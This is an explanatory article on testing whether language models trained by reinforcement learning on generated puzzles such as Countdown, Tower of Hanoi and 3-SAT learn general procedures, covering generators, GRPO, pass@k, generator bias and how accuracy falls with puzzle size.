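# Testing puzzle-solving algorithms learned through reinforcement learning on larger instances

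## Background: reinforcement learning on puzzles made by a program

Researchers train and test language models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The player gets a handful of whole numbers and must use each exactly once to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) gives the example of 4, 3, 2 and 2 with the target 16, which 2 × 2 × 3 + 4 solves. 4 × 3 + 2 + 2 and (4 + 3) × 2 + 2 also work.

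In reinforcement learning on puzzles, a model attempts a puzzle, a program scores the attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Because a program also generates the puzzles, an experimenter can train the model on small puzzles and test it on larger ones. The results are evidence about whether the model has learned a general method for the puzzle or something that works only on small ones.

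### Writing, checking and solving a puzzle

*(The Final) Countdown* (Alliot, 2015) dates the game to a French television programme of 1972 and a British one of 1982, in which contestants get six numbers and a target between 101 and 999 and may leave some numbers unused. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) used the game with language models, with four numbers and targets from 10 to 100. Five numbers would have been awkward at the time because a written-out search can run to 60,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), which was more than a standard model could hold.

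A generator is a program that produces puzzles from chosen settings. Park and colleagues' generator works backwards from a solution. It starts with an expression such as A × B × C + D, replaces each letter with a random whole number from 1 to 99, and calculates the result. If the result is also a whole number from 1 to 99, it becomes the target. Otherwise, the generator draws new numbers. The player sees only the numbers and the target. To make a puzzle with three or six numbers, the generator starts with an expression that has three or six letters and follows the same steps.

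Checking an answer takes even less work than making a puzzle. A second program reads the expression, confirms that it uses each number once, and evaluates it. It doesn't need an answer key, so all three solutions to the opening puzzle count as correct.

Solving is harder, and the work grows quickly with size. Alliot describes an exhaustive search that picks two of the n numbers, which allows n(n − 1)/2 choices, and combines them with one of the four operations. It puts the result back, which leaves n − 1 numbers, and repeats until one number is left. If that number is not the target, the search returns to the last choice and tries another. Multiplying the choices at every step gives at most n!(n − 1)!2ⁿ⁻¹ paths. The table lists this count beside the number of distinct expression shapes that Park and colleagues found, counting (A + B) + C and C + (A + B) as one shape.

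| Numbers in the puzzle | Distinct shapes | Search paths, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 48 |
| 4 | 96 | 1,152 |
| 5 | 558 | 46,080 |
| 6 | 3,494 | 2,764,800 |

A short program can carry out this search for any n, given enough time. Alliot's program took about a hundredth of a second for a set of six.

Many other puzzles have the same parts. *RLVE* (2025) defines such an environment as a text template, a problem generator and a verifier, with a difficulty level that the experimenter sets. In its sorting task, a higher level means a longer list. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators with matching checkers, covering areas such as algebra, logic, graphs and games. Its argument that generated puzzles remove the worry about memorisation, because no two are identical, is too strong for small puzzles. In up to 10 million draws, Park and colleagues'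 generator produced only 188 different puzzles of the shape A × B × C × D, since few products of four numbers stay below 100. An experimenter still has to keep some puzzles out of the training, and Park and colleagues set aside ten of each shape.

### One round of training

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training in which a model earns a reward only when a program confirms that its answer is correct. Earlier methods used a second neural network to score answers.

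A common algorithm for RLVR is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A round begins with a puzzle, to which the model writes several separate attempts. Each attempt consists of a reasoning trace, which is the text before the final answer, and then the answer. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. The checker gives each one a reward, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

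advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that four attempts at the opening puzzle end as follows.

| Final answer | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 + 2 + 2 | 16 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 4 × 2 × 2 | 16, but without the 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| (4 + 3 + 2) × 2 | 18 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 × 3 × 2 − 2 | 22 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets 0.75 ÷ 0.43 and the others get −0.25 ÷ 0.43. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so that every token of the correct attempt becomes somewhat more likely and every token of the other three somewhat less likely. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model keep the training stable from round to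 round. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, and Park and colleagues used four for most of their training.

If three of the four attempts had been right, each correct one would have received only +0.58 and the single failure −1.73, so the rarer outcome in a group always carries more weight. If all four had been wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about any group with equal scores, however many of its answers were wrong. This matters particularly for hard puzzles, because a model that never solves a given puzzle, even by luck, has no correct attempt to build on.

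Experiments differ in how they calculate advantages and rewards. Park and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages calculated above would be +0.75 and −0.25. They also split the reward, giving 0.1 for a properly formatted expression and 0.9 more for a correct one. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) likewise gives 0.1 for a wrong but well-formatted answer, on a widely used set of Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers. However, Park and colleagues report that with partial credit, small models often ended up earning only the formatting reward.

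In all these versions the reward depends on the answer and its format, not on the reasoning. A trace that finds the right sum by methodical search receives the same advantage as one that finds it by luck. The reward does not favour a method that would also work on larger puzzles over one that happens to work on the training puzzles.

### Starting points and pass@k

The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study. It may have had only pretraining, where it learned to predict text, or it may have had further training too. This is often supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate solutions from another source. SFT can therefore show a model a method that it would never have produced itself, whereas plain RLVR works only with the model's own attempts. The choice of base model can matter a great deal. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving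 Reasoners* (2025), Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models of about the same size, improved very differently when trained on Countdown.

To compare a model before and after training, researchers often use pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Simply drawing k answers per question gives a noisy figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate for each question

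pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. For the four attempts in the table, with one correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model succeeds, while pass@k at a large k comes closer to measuring whether it can succeed at all. The two can move in different directions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models caught up and overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) examined a graph-colouring task in which training raised single-attempt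 accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both the base and trained models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts per puzzle.

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k, most of all on small puzzles with few possible answers. Before any reinforcement learning, the smallest model in Park and colleagues' study, with 1.5 billion parameters, got about 2% of its answers right on three-number Countdown, but its pass@32 was 42%. They attributed this to random guessing, since the model tended to try one expression after another until it reached its length limit. Yue and colleagues read a sample of successful traces by hand and found valid reasoning in most of them.

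### A general procedure or a size-bound heuristic

Suppose a model was trained by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three and four numbers, sizes that make up its training range, and now solves nearly all new four-number puzzles. It may have learned a general procedure, a single method that gives correct answers at every size as long as there is room to carry it out. Alliot's exhaustive search is one such procedure, though a model could have a faster one. Or the model may have learned a size-bound heuristic, which works inside the training range for reasons that stop holding on larger puzzles.

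A heuristic of this kind could score 100% in the training range. For example, a model could have learned all 114 shapes that exist for three and four numbers and try the given numbers in each. Every solvable puzzle in that range fits one of these shapes, but none of them has enough places for five numbers. A looser heuristic would be to multiply two numbers to get near the target and then make up the difference with the rest. This may often work when two numbers are left over but fail when four are left, because all of them must be used.

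Testing on more four-number puzzles can detect a model that has memorised particular puzzles, but not one that has memorised the 96 shapes, because the new puzzles have the same shapes with different numbers. Experimenters can get a little further by withholding some shapes from training, as Park and colleagues did with A ÷ B + C and its four-number extensions, but this only tests for shortcuts that someone thought of in advance.

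Size extrapolation, which Park and colleagues call length generalization, means solving puzzles larger or deeper than any in the training range. A model that reliably solves five-number puzzles cannot be using the heuristic of working from a list of shapes for three and four numbers. Failure is harder to interpret, because even a model that follows a sound procedure has more steps to get wrong on a larger puzzle and may reach its output limit before it finishes. The pattern of decline in accuracy as puzzles grow is therefore more informative than the decline alone.

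Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates skills or makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the evidence from released models favours the second view. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, and found that problems the starting model had missed in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points, net of the reverse cases. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) supports the first view with controlled experiments in which models that knew two functions separately learned through reinforcement learning to apply one after the other. Qu thinks the answer depends on the state of the base model, and found that even models with every component skill could fail to improve if they never sampled a complete solution. With a generator, researchers can choose a puzzle size at which the base model almost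 never succeeds. In Park and colleagues' study, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a pass@32 of only 2% on five-number puzzles before training. If training on smaller puzzles makes a model good at that size, it has done more than repeat complete solutions that the base model already produced there with any frequency. But the base model might already know how to search and merely do it too carelessly to finish. Training that made it more careful would then improve its results on larger puzzles without teaching it anything new about searching.

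## How the test is built: what grows and what must stay fixed

Increasing a Countdown puzzle from four numbers to six also increases the operations in its solution from three to five and gives an exhaustive search up to 2,400 times as many paths. Any of these three changes could lower accuracy, so an experimenter has to know which quantities a generator's size setting changes and keep the others as constant as possible.

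### What "larger" can mean

The most obvious thing that grows is the number of elements, such as the numbers in Countdown or the vertices of a graph. The number of steps in a solution can grow much faster. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The player has to move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the others back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 moves, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, although the short rules and the method stay the same.

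Graph colouring grows differently. The task is to give each of n vertices one of c colours so that no two connected vertices share a colour. The answer is only n entries long, but there are cⁿ candidates. Here the branching of the search grows, meaning the number of options at each step and the combinations they lead to.

| n | Moves for n disks | Colours to write for n vertices | Candidate colourings with 3 colours |
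|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 5 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 3,486,784,401 |

To solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, a model has to write over a million moves, even if it applies the method perfectly. To colour a graph with 20 vertices, it writes only one colour for each vertex, but the length of the search beforehand depends on how good its choices are.

The number of answers required per question can also grow. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) studies models on function inversion, where the task is to find inputs that produce a given output. If the function is x² and the output is 9, the model may be required to find just one input or both 3 and −3. To find both, it has to keep searching after finding the first.

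Finally, the written solution can become longer without any step becoming harder. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters a single prompt containing 64 unrelated multiplications, each a three-digit number times a two-digit one, to answer in order. Accuracy fell below 5% on the last ones, counting unanswered problems as wrong. When they cut the text every 2,048 tokens and let the model continue from the question and the last 256 tokens of the text, accuracy stayed above 60% throughout. For this model, a long text was enough to make accuracy collapse, even though the problems did not get harder.

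Some generators control these quantities separately. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varies the number of reasoning steps independently of the distractors and interacting structures around the correct path. For logic, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one setting for proof depth and another for the number of candidate conclusions.

### Why size is not difficulty

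Allowing a fourth colour raises the number of candidate colourings of a 20-vertex graph from about 3.5 billion to 1.1 trillion. But every valid colouring with three colours is still valid when a fourth is allowed, so the puzzle is no harder to solve.

Larger graphs can be easier to search, too. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, examined NLGraph, a benchmark that asks whether a path connects two nodes. They measured difficulty by lookahead, which is the number of rounds of breadth-first search (visiting all nodes one step away, then all nodes two steps away, and so on) needed to determine the correct first step. In a chain of nodes the lookahead is 1 however long the chain is, because there is only one way to go. In a random graph, the lookahead cannot on average exceed the average path length, which is approximately

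(ln N − 0.577) ÷ ln(pN) + 0.5

where N is the number of nodes and p is the chance that an edge joins any two of them. The "hard" graphs in NLGraph have at least 26 nodes and a p of at least 0.3, which gives about 1.8. With 1,000 nodes and the same p, the formula gives 1.6, since each node now has far more neighbours. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% and 96% on these graphs, which says little about deep search. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore built their own generator, which sets the lookahead (from 2 to 800) and the number of branches at the starting node (from 2 to 16) separately.

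Random 3-SAT is the best-known example of a puzzle whose difficulty doesn't depend on size alone. A 3-SAT formula consists of variables that can be true or false and clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and a solution makes every clause true. When there are few clauses per variable, almost every random formula has many solutions and a search soon finds one. With many clauses per variable, almost no formula has a solution and a search soon runs into contradictions. The hardest formulas are in between, near a critical ratio of about 4.267 clauses per variable. At that ratio, according to *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025), a random formula is equally likely to have a solution or not. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) ran a conventional solver on formulas with 75 variables. The median number of guesses it made rose to a sharp peak near the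 critical ratio and fell again beyond it.

This makes it easy to generate large but easy formulas by accident. Suppose a model trains on formulas with 20 variables and 85 clauses, a ratio of 4.25. If the size setting adds variables but no clauses, a formula with 80 variables has a ratio of about 1.1 and almost certainly has many solutions. The model would appear to solve formulas with four times as many variables as those in training, but the problem would have become easier. To stay near the critical ratio, the generator would need about 341 clauses. Even then the match is not exact, because in formulas of finite size the peak shifts somewhat with the number of variables.

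A fixed ratio doesn't guarantee a fixed difficulty either. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, built two families of unsolvable formulas with nearly the same ratio. At about 60 variables, a standard solver ran into a median of 5,550 dead ends on one family and 117 on the other. On smaller formulas from both families, the language models Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 were 20 and 17 percentage points more accurate on the family that was easier for the solver, but Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate on it. The models only had to say whether a solution existed, so the result may not carry over to tasks that require a full solution. Still, it suggests that difficulty for a solver is a poor substitute for measuring a model's accuracy at each size.

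### The bias in common Countdown generators

Countdown has no critical ratio, but its generators can still be biased toward easy puzzles. The usual method, as Park and colleagues describe it, is to pick a random order of operations, fill in random operators and numbers, and keep the puzzle if the result is a whole number from 1 to 99.

This favours sums from the start, because addition gives the same result in any order and with any brackets. Four numbers can be arranged in 24 orders, each with five ways to place the brackets, which makes 120 ways in total. All 120 can produce A + B + C + D, but only one can produce A ÷ (B − C ÷ D).

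The limit on the target removes most multiplications and divisions. Of the 9,801 ordered pairs of numbers from 1 to 99, 4,851 have a sum of at most 99, and the same number have a positive difference. Only 473 have a product of at most 99, and only 473 divide without a remainder. So an addition or subtraction gives a whole number from 1 to 99 about half the time, and a multiplication or division does so about 5% of the time.

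The widely used set of three- and four-number puzzles shows these effects. Park and colleagues sampled 10,000 of its training puzzles and found that 18 of the 114 possible expression shapes solved none of them. In the 1,000 test puzzles, 36 shapes solved none. They also found that two public generators, from Stream of Search and Reasoning Gym, wrongly exclude puzzles whose solution includes a fraction as an intermediate result, such as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24.

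In a test of size extrapolation, the larger puzzles may have the same bias, so a model that mostly adds and subtracts could do well on five or six numbers without having learned to plan a multiplication or division. The bias also harms training. When Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the common set, its accuracy rose smoothly, but at least a tenth of the four-number shapes never appeared in its output, and it ended up well below a model trained on balanced puzzles.

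Their remedy is to choose the shape first, as their own generator does. The target was 4,000 different training puzzles per shape, which 99 of the 114 shapes reached. The larger test sets contain ten puzzles for each five-number shape and one for each six-number shape. This balances the shapes used to build the puzzles but not the shapes of a model's solutions, since a puzzle built from one shape may also have solutions of other shapes.

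The same idea works for graphs. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that a simple random generator mostly produced graphs with a lookahead of 1 or 2. A second generator built each graph to have a chosen lookahead, so that every lookahead value was equally common in training.

### Size settings in Reasoning Gym and its successors

Reasoning Gym, the library by Stojanovski and colleagues, has three kinds of settings. Difficulty parameters control quantities such as the number of vertices or the length of a word. Structural parameters control properties such as the depth of a proof. Stylistic parameters change variable names, number formats and framing, and should not affect difficulty. Many settings are ranges, and the generator picks a value from the range for each puzzle. The generator can store the settings with each puzzle so that experimenters can later sort results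 by size.

The library comes with an easy and a hard configuration for most tasks. Some of them look like this:

| Task | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 4–6 numbers | 3–9 numbers |
| Tower of Hanoi | 3–7 disks | 5–10 disks |
| Graph colouring | 10 vertices, 3 colours | 10–20 vertices, 4 colours |
| Sums | 2–6 terms of 1–4 digits | 5–8 terms of 4–6 digits |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 8–12 empty cells | 6–10 empty cells |

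These configurations are unsuitable for testing size extrapolation. Most of the ranges overlap, and the hard Countdown set even includes puzzles smaller than any in the easy set. The hard sums have both more terms and longer numbers, and the hard Sudokus have fewer cells to fill in. Stojanovski and colleagues report that o3-mini lost 33.8 percentage points on graph tasks and 71.9 on code tasks between easy and hard, and they suggest that models may be applying solution templates instead of robust strategies. But so many settings change together that the drop could equally come from longer inputs or from more steps where the model can make a mistake. An experimenter can avoid this by setting the ranges by hand, such as by training on Countdown with three and four numbers and testing only on six.

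*RLVE* has 400 environments, each with a single whole-number difficulty level. It requires any easier problem to be part of a harder one or reducible to it. For instance, a model that can sort any list of N + 1 numbers can sort any list of N by adding a number smaller than all the others and ignoring it afterwards. This rules out oddities like the Sudoku settings above, but it doesn't guarantee that typical puzzles get harder as the level rises. A large 3-SAT formula can contain any smaller one, but most large random formulas are easy when the ratio of clauses to variables is low.

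The 2026 successors mainly add variety. *TRON* (2026) offers 520 visual environments with their own difficulty levels, and *ReSyn* (2026) uses a language model to produce new environments and the code that checks the answers. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) presents parallel versions of the same problems in different languages. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) adds most directly to the ways a puzzle can grow, by feeding the output of one environment into another. If f sorts a list and g adds up its first three numbers, then g(f(x)) is a new task that a program can still check, and the number of environments in the chain becomes a size setting.

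### Controls for a sound test

The test sizes must all lie outside the training range, which is harder to ensure when the difficulty changes during training. *RLVE*, for example, raises an environment's top difficulty level whenever the model reaches 90% accuracy at that level, and it sets no upper limit. The experimenter therefore learns the training range only when training ends and has to choose the test sizes after that.

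Wording should be the same at every size, because models can be sensitive to it. Verma took formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no hole shared, then renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses. The logic was unchanged, but Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7%. Llama 4 got almost all of the formulas wrong in either form. If the larger puzzles in a test also had a different layout, a drop like Llama 3.3's could easily be mistaken for a failure to extrapolate.

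Larger puzzles also tend to introduce new symbols. A model trained on graphs whose vertices are numbered 0 to 9 receives its first two-digit label when a graph has an eleventh vertex. Drawing labels at random from the same pool in training and testing solves this, as long as the pool is big enough for the largest test graph. In Countdown, Park and colleagues keep all numbers and targets between 1 and 99 at every puzzle size.

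The token budget, the maximum length of text for one answer, has to leave room for the solution. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, so at ten tokens per move the answer alone takes over 10,000 tokens. Park and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for three and four numbers, 2,048 for five and 4,096 for six. The budget doubles with each number beyond four, while the maximum number of search paths grows 40-fold and then 60-fold. These budgets are ample for writing down an answer, but a model that searched exhaustively would run out of tokens.

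A test should also include a check for shortcuts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 75 variables, most models scored close to 100% at 3.5 clauses per variable and close to zero at 5 or more, because they classified nearly every formula as satisfiable. To expose this, the researchers paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one that differed by one small edit, and gave credit only for classifying both correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" scores 50% on ordinary accuracy and zero on the pairs. With 25 or more variables, all the models except GPT-5 had an ordinary accuracy of around 50%, and many scored below 20% on the pairs, less than the 25% expected from coin flips. GPT-5 reached 79% at 25 variables.

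Testers need the base model's score at each size to tell what the reinforcement learning added. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model in Park and colleagues' study solved 88% of puzzles with three numbers within 32 attempts (pass@32), 36% with four, 8% with five and 2% with six. If the trained model then solved a third of the four-number puzzles, it would have gained nothing by this measure, while the same score on six-number puzzles would be a large improvement.

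Results are easier to compare across experiments when researchers report the extrapolation ratio, the size tested divided by the largest size trained on. Training on Countdown puzzles with up to four numbers and testing on six gives a ratio of 1.5. The ratio depends heavily on which quantity researchers count. Going from 7 disks to 10 in the Tower of Hanoi is a ratio of 1.4 in disks but 8.1 in moves. Going from 10 vertices to 20 in three-colour graph colouring is a ratio of 2 in vertices but about 59,000 in candidate colourings. Each step is another chance to make a mistake, so the number of steps is usually more useful for predicting how far accuracy should fall.

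## How accuracy should fall with size under a general procedure and under a shortcut

A model that follows a correct method but sometimes makes a mistake should lose accuracy on larger puzzles at a rate experimenters can calculate from the number of steps. A model whose shortcut works only up to a certain size need not follow the same curve on puzzles larger than those it trained on. Comparing the measured decline with the calculated one helps distinguish them, although both kinds of model can produce misleading curves.

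### What a general procedure means for a model with limited room

Every language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a general procedure should be expected to succeed only at sizes whose working fits within that limit. Suppose a model writes ten tokens per move in the Tower of Hanoi and has a budget of 32,000 tokens. It has room for the 2,047 moves that 11 disks require but not the 4,095 that 12 require, so failing at 12 disks is not evidence against its method. With twice the budget, the model should be able to attempt 12 disks without further training, whereas a model that had only memorised the move lists for up to 11 disks would not benefit from the larger budget.

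It is not obvious that a neural network can learn a method of this kind. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process the tokens of a text in parallel through a fixed number of layers and produce one new token at a time. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that a transformer applies the same parameters to a text of any length. Their simplest example is counting from one number to another. To choose the next token, the model can look up the two endpoints and read the last number it wrote. If that number is the upper endpoint, it stops. Otherwise, it adds one. This works however far apart the endpoints are. Small transformers trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect on counts of 100.

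### Earlier work on length generalization

Before RLVR became common, researchers studied size extrapolation as "length generalization". They mostly used supervised training, and the models often extrapolated poorly.

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested models on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of ones. Models of 244 million to 64 billion parameters, fine-tuned on strings of up to about 20 digits, all did well at those lengths and poorly on longer strings, and model size made little difference. In another version, every string had 30 digits and only the number of ones varied. A model trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones was 100% accurate in that range and no better than chance outside it. Anil and colleagues concluded that the model was counting all the ones at once and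 converting the count into an answer, instead of going through the string and switching between even and odd at each 1. Such a model could learn the right answers for 14 and 15 ones without learning the answer for 21.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the full working. The researchers then searched the training data for the intermediate calculations in each test problem, and found those behind correct answers much more often than those behind wrong ones. They took this as a sign that the model was matching familiar parts of a computation instead of applying the rules of multiplication. This evidence is a correlation, but the model's written working also supports their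 interpretation. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from the training, 82% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working.

To explain why counting extrapolates and parity doesn't, Zhou and colleagues defined a small programming language, RASP-L, in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. They conjectured that a transformer will probably extrapolate if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training data. Counting, sorting and finding the most frequent item in a list have short programs, but parity and ordinary addition don't. On those two tasks, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training.

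When the models instead kept a written record of intermediate results as they worked through a parity problem, most of those trained on strings of more than 35 digits solved 50-digit strings perfectly. A transformer has too few layers to do 50 calculations in a single pass when each depends on the one before. With a written record, it needs to do only one per pass.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more exact version of the conjecture, based on C-RASP, a formal language for expressing counts and comparisons. This version predicts that transformers extrapolate on a task if and only if C-RASP can express a solution. The prediction has matched experiments well, but transformers fail to extrapolate on parity for strings with at most k ones, even when k is only 50, although C-RASP can express a solution. Zetzsche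 and colleagues attribute the failure to the amount of data required. Their upper bound on the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with k for this task, but only polynomially for checking whether a string has more than k ones. So a transformer may be able to represent a general procedure but be very unlikely to learn it from the examples it gets.

### The constant-slip model

Suppose that a model does know a general procedure. Assume that each step goes wrong with the same probability e, the slip rate, regardless of what happened before, and that a single mistake ruins the answer. The model must then get every step right, so

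accuracy = (1 − e)^steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. Accuracy falls to a chosen level s after about ln(s) ÷ ln(1 − e) steps. A model that makes one error per thousand steps has an even chance of completing about 693 steps, and one that makes one error per ten thousand has the same chance of completing about 6,931. An improvement too small to notice on short puzzles can therefore make a large difference on long ones.

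The decline is severe in the Tower of Hanoi, where the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a hypothetical model that can only reproduce memorised move lists for up to seven disks.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy at e = 0.001 | Accuracy at e = 0.0001 | Memorised lists only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% | 0% |
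| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% | 0% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% | 0% |

Each disk added to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the accuracy. A model that uses the general method and gets 999 of every 1,000 moves right still fails 98 times out of 100 with 12 disks. If an experimenter tested only 7 and 12 disks, the drop from 88% to 2% would look like a collapse, which is part of why researchers disagree about the failures of released reasoning models on this puzzle. In a task with one step per element, the same error rate would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point between 7 and 12 elements. When accuracy is plotted on a logarithmic scale against the number of steps, a constant error rate appears as a straight line.

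An experimenter can also estimate the slip rate inside the training range and use it to predict accuracy on larger puzzles. An accuracy of 88% with seven disks implies a slip rate of about 0.001, which predicts 36% with ten. However, small errors in the estimate cause large errors in the prediction. If the 88% comes from 100 attempts, the margin of error is about six percentage points, and the prediction for ten disks ranges from about 20% to 61%. A measured accuracy of 30% would therefore not be evidence against a general procedure, but 2% would need another explanation.

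Repeated sampling is another check. If slips are random, a model that solves the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time should succeed at least once in ten attempts about 99% of the time. If the model lacks a method for that size, ten attempts should help much less.

### Why real models depart from the formula

A model's slip rate can rise during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models did not have to plan, only to look up numbers and add them accurately. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but in more than half of its runs it had made a mistake within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the earlier turns contained, the less accurate the later answers were. Larger models had this problem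 too.

Qwen3's thinking models, which had learned through reinforcement learning to write a reasoning trace, had stable accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have directed the models towards completing the task instead of continuing the text in the same style. But the system also removed the reasoning traces from earlier turns, which may have been enough to stop the errors from spreading.

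Models can also recover from mistakes, which slows the decline. Dziri and colleagues include this in their analysis. If s is the chance of being on track after some step and c is the chance of getting back on track after an error, then the chance of being on track one step later is

s(1 − e) + (1 − s)c

Over many steps, accuracy approaches c ÷ (c + e). With e = 0.001 and c = 0.01, it levels off at about 91% instead of falling to zero. Dziri and colleagues expected c to be tiny because they were thinking of a wrong intermediate result that leads to the right answer by luck. A model that checks and corrects its work before answering could have a much higher c.

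Some steps may also be much harder than others. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) put the complete strategy for a puzzle in the prompt and had models produce one move at a time from the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini never exceeded 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces on a single row have to swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The model made almost no errors on most of these moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time.

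Pushkin and Abbé tried to correct these errors by taking several answers from the model for each move and choosing the most common. The model then solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, although the number of moves increases only from 143 to 195. If the error rate per move were constant, the result for 11 pieces would imply 69% accuracy for 13. Voting failed because the model kept giving the same wrong answer on the hard moves. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly even when a model is given the correct procedure, if larger puzzles contain positions that it consistently gets wrong.

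### Reading a break at the edge of the training range

With a size-bound heuristic, accuracy may hold up to the largest size in training and then drop abruptly. A drop at that point is more informative than a low score on a large puzzle, but new labels or a full token budget could cause one at the same size by coincidence. Training a second copy of the model on a different range of sizes helps distinguish these causes. If the drop moves with the range, the cause lies in what the model learned, but if it stays at the same size, the cause is more likely to be the budget or some feature of the larger puzzles.

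Errors in individual steps can show more directly whether a model uses a general procedure or a shortcut. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models to write out the running parity after each digit. On strings longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, which they got right on shorter strings. Accumulated slips cannot explain this, because so few steps had come before. By contrast, when a 128-billion-parameter model received a few worked examples in its prompt during both fine-tuning and testing, its error rate stayed about the same from step to step, as in the constant-slip model.

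A gradual decline in accuracy is weaker evidence for a general procedure than it may seem, because a heuristic can produce the same curve. Suppose a model adds long numbers from left to right and decides whether a column receives a carry by looking only at the next two columns to the right. This works unless the carry comes from further away. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to nine, which happens one time in ten with random digits, so it passes through two columns in a row only one time in a hundred. The heuristic would solve about 80% of random 50-digit sums, and its accuracy would decline smoothly with length, as would the accuracy of a model that used a correct procedure but made occasional errors.

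Zhou and colleagues observed something similar in trained models. When they added markers to help the models match up digits, the models extrapolated to longer random sums whether they wrote the answer from left to right or from right to left. They then tested sums like 381 + 619, in which a carry runs through every column. The models that wrote from right to left still extrapolated, but those that wrote from left to right failed completely on carries longer than any in training. The left-to-right models also extrapolated when their training data included more long carries.

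High accuracy on large puzzles rules out only shortcuts that fail on the puzzles in the test. Randomly generated puzzles, however large, may rarely include the cases that would expose a shortcut, so experimenters have to think about what a shortcut might ignore and generate puzzles where that information matters.

### Shortest paths on new maps and over longer distances

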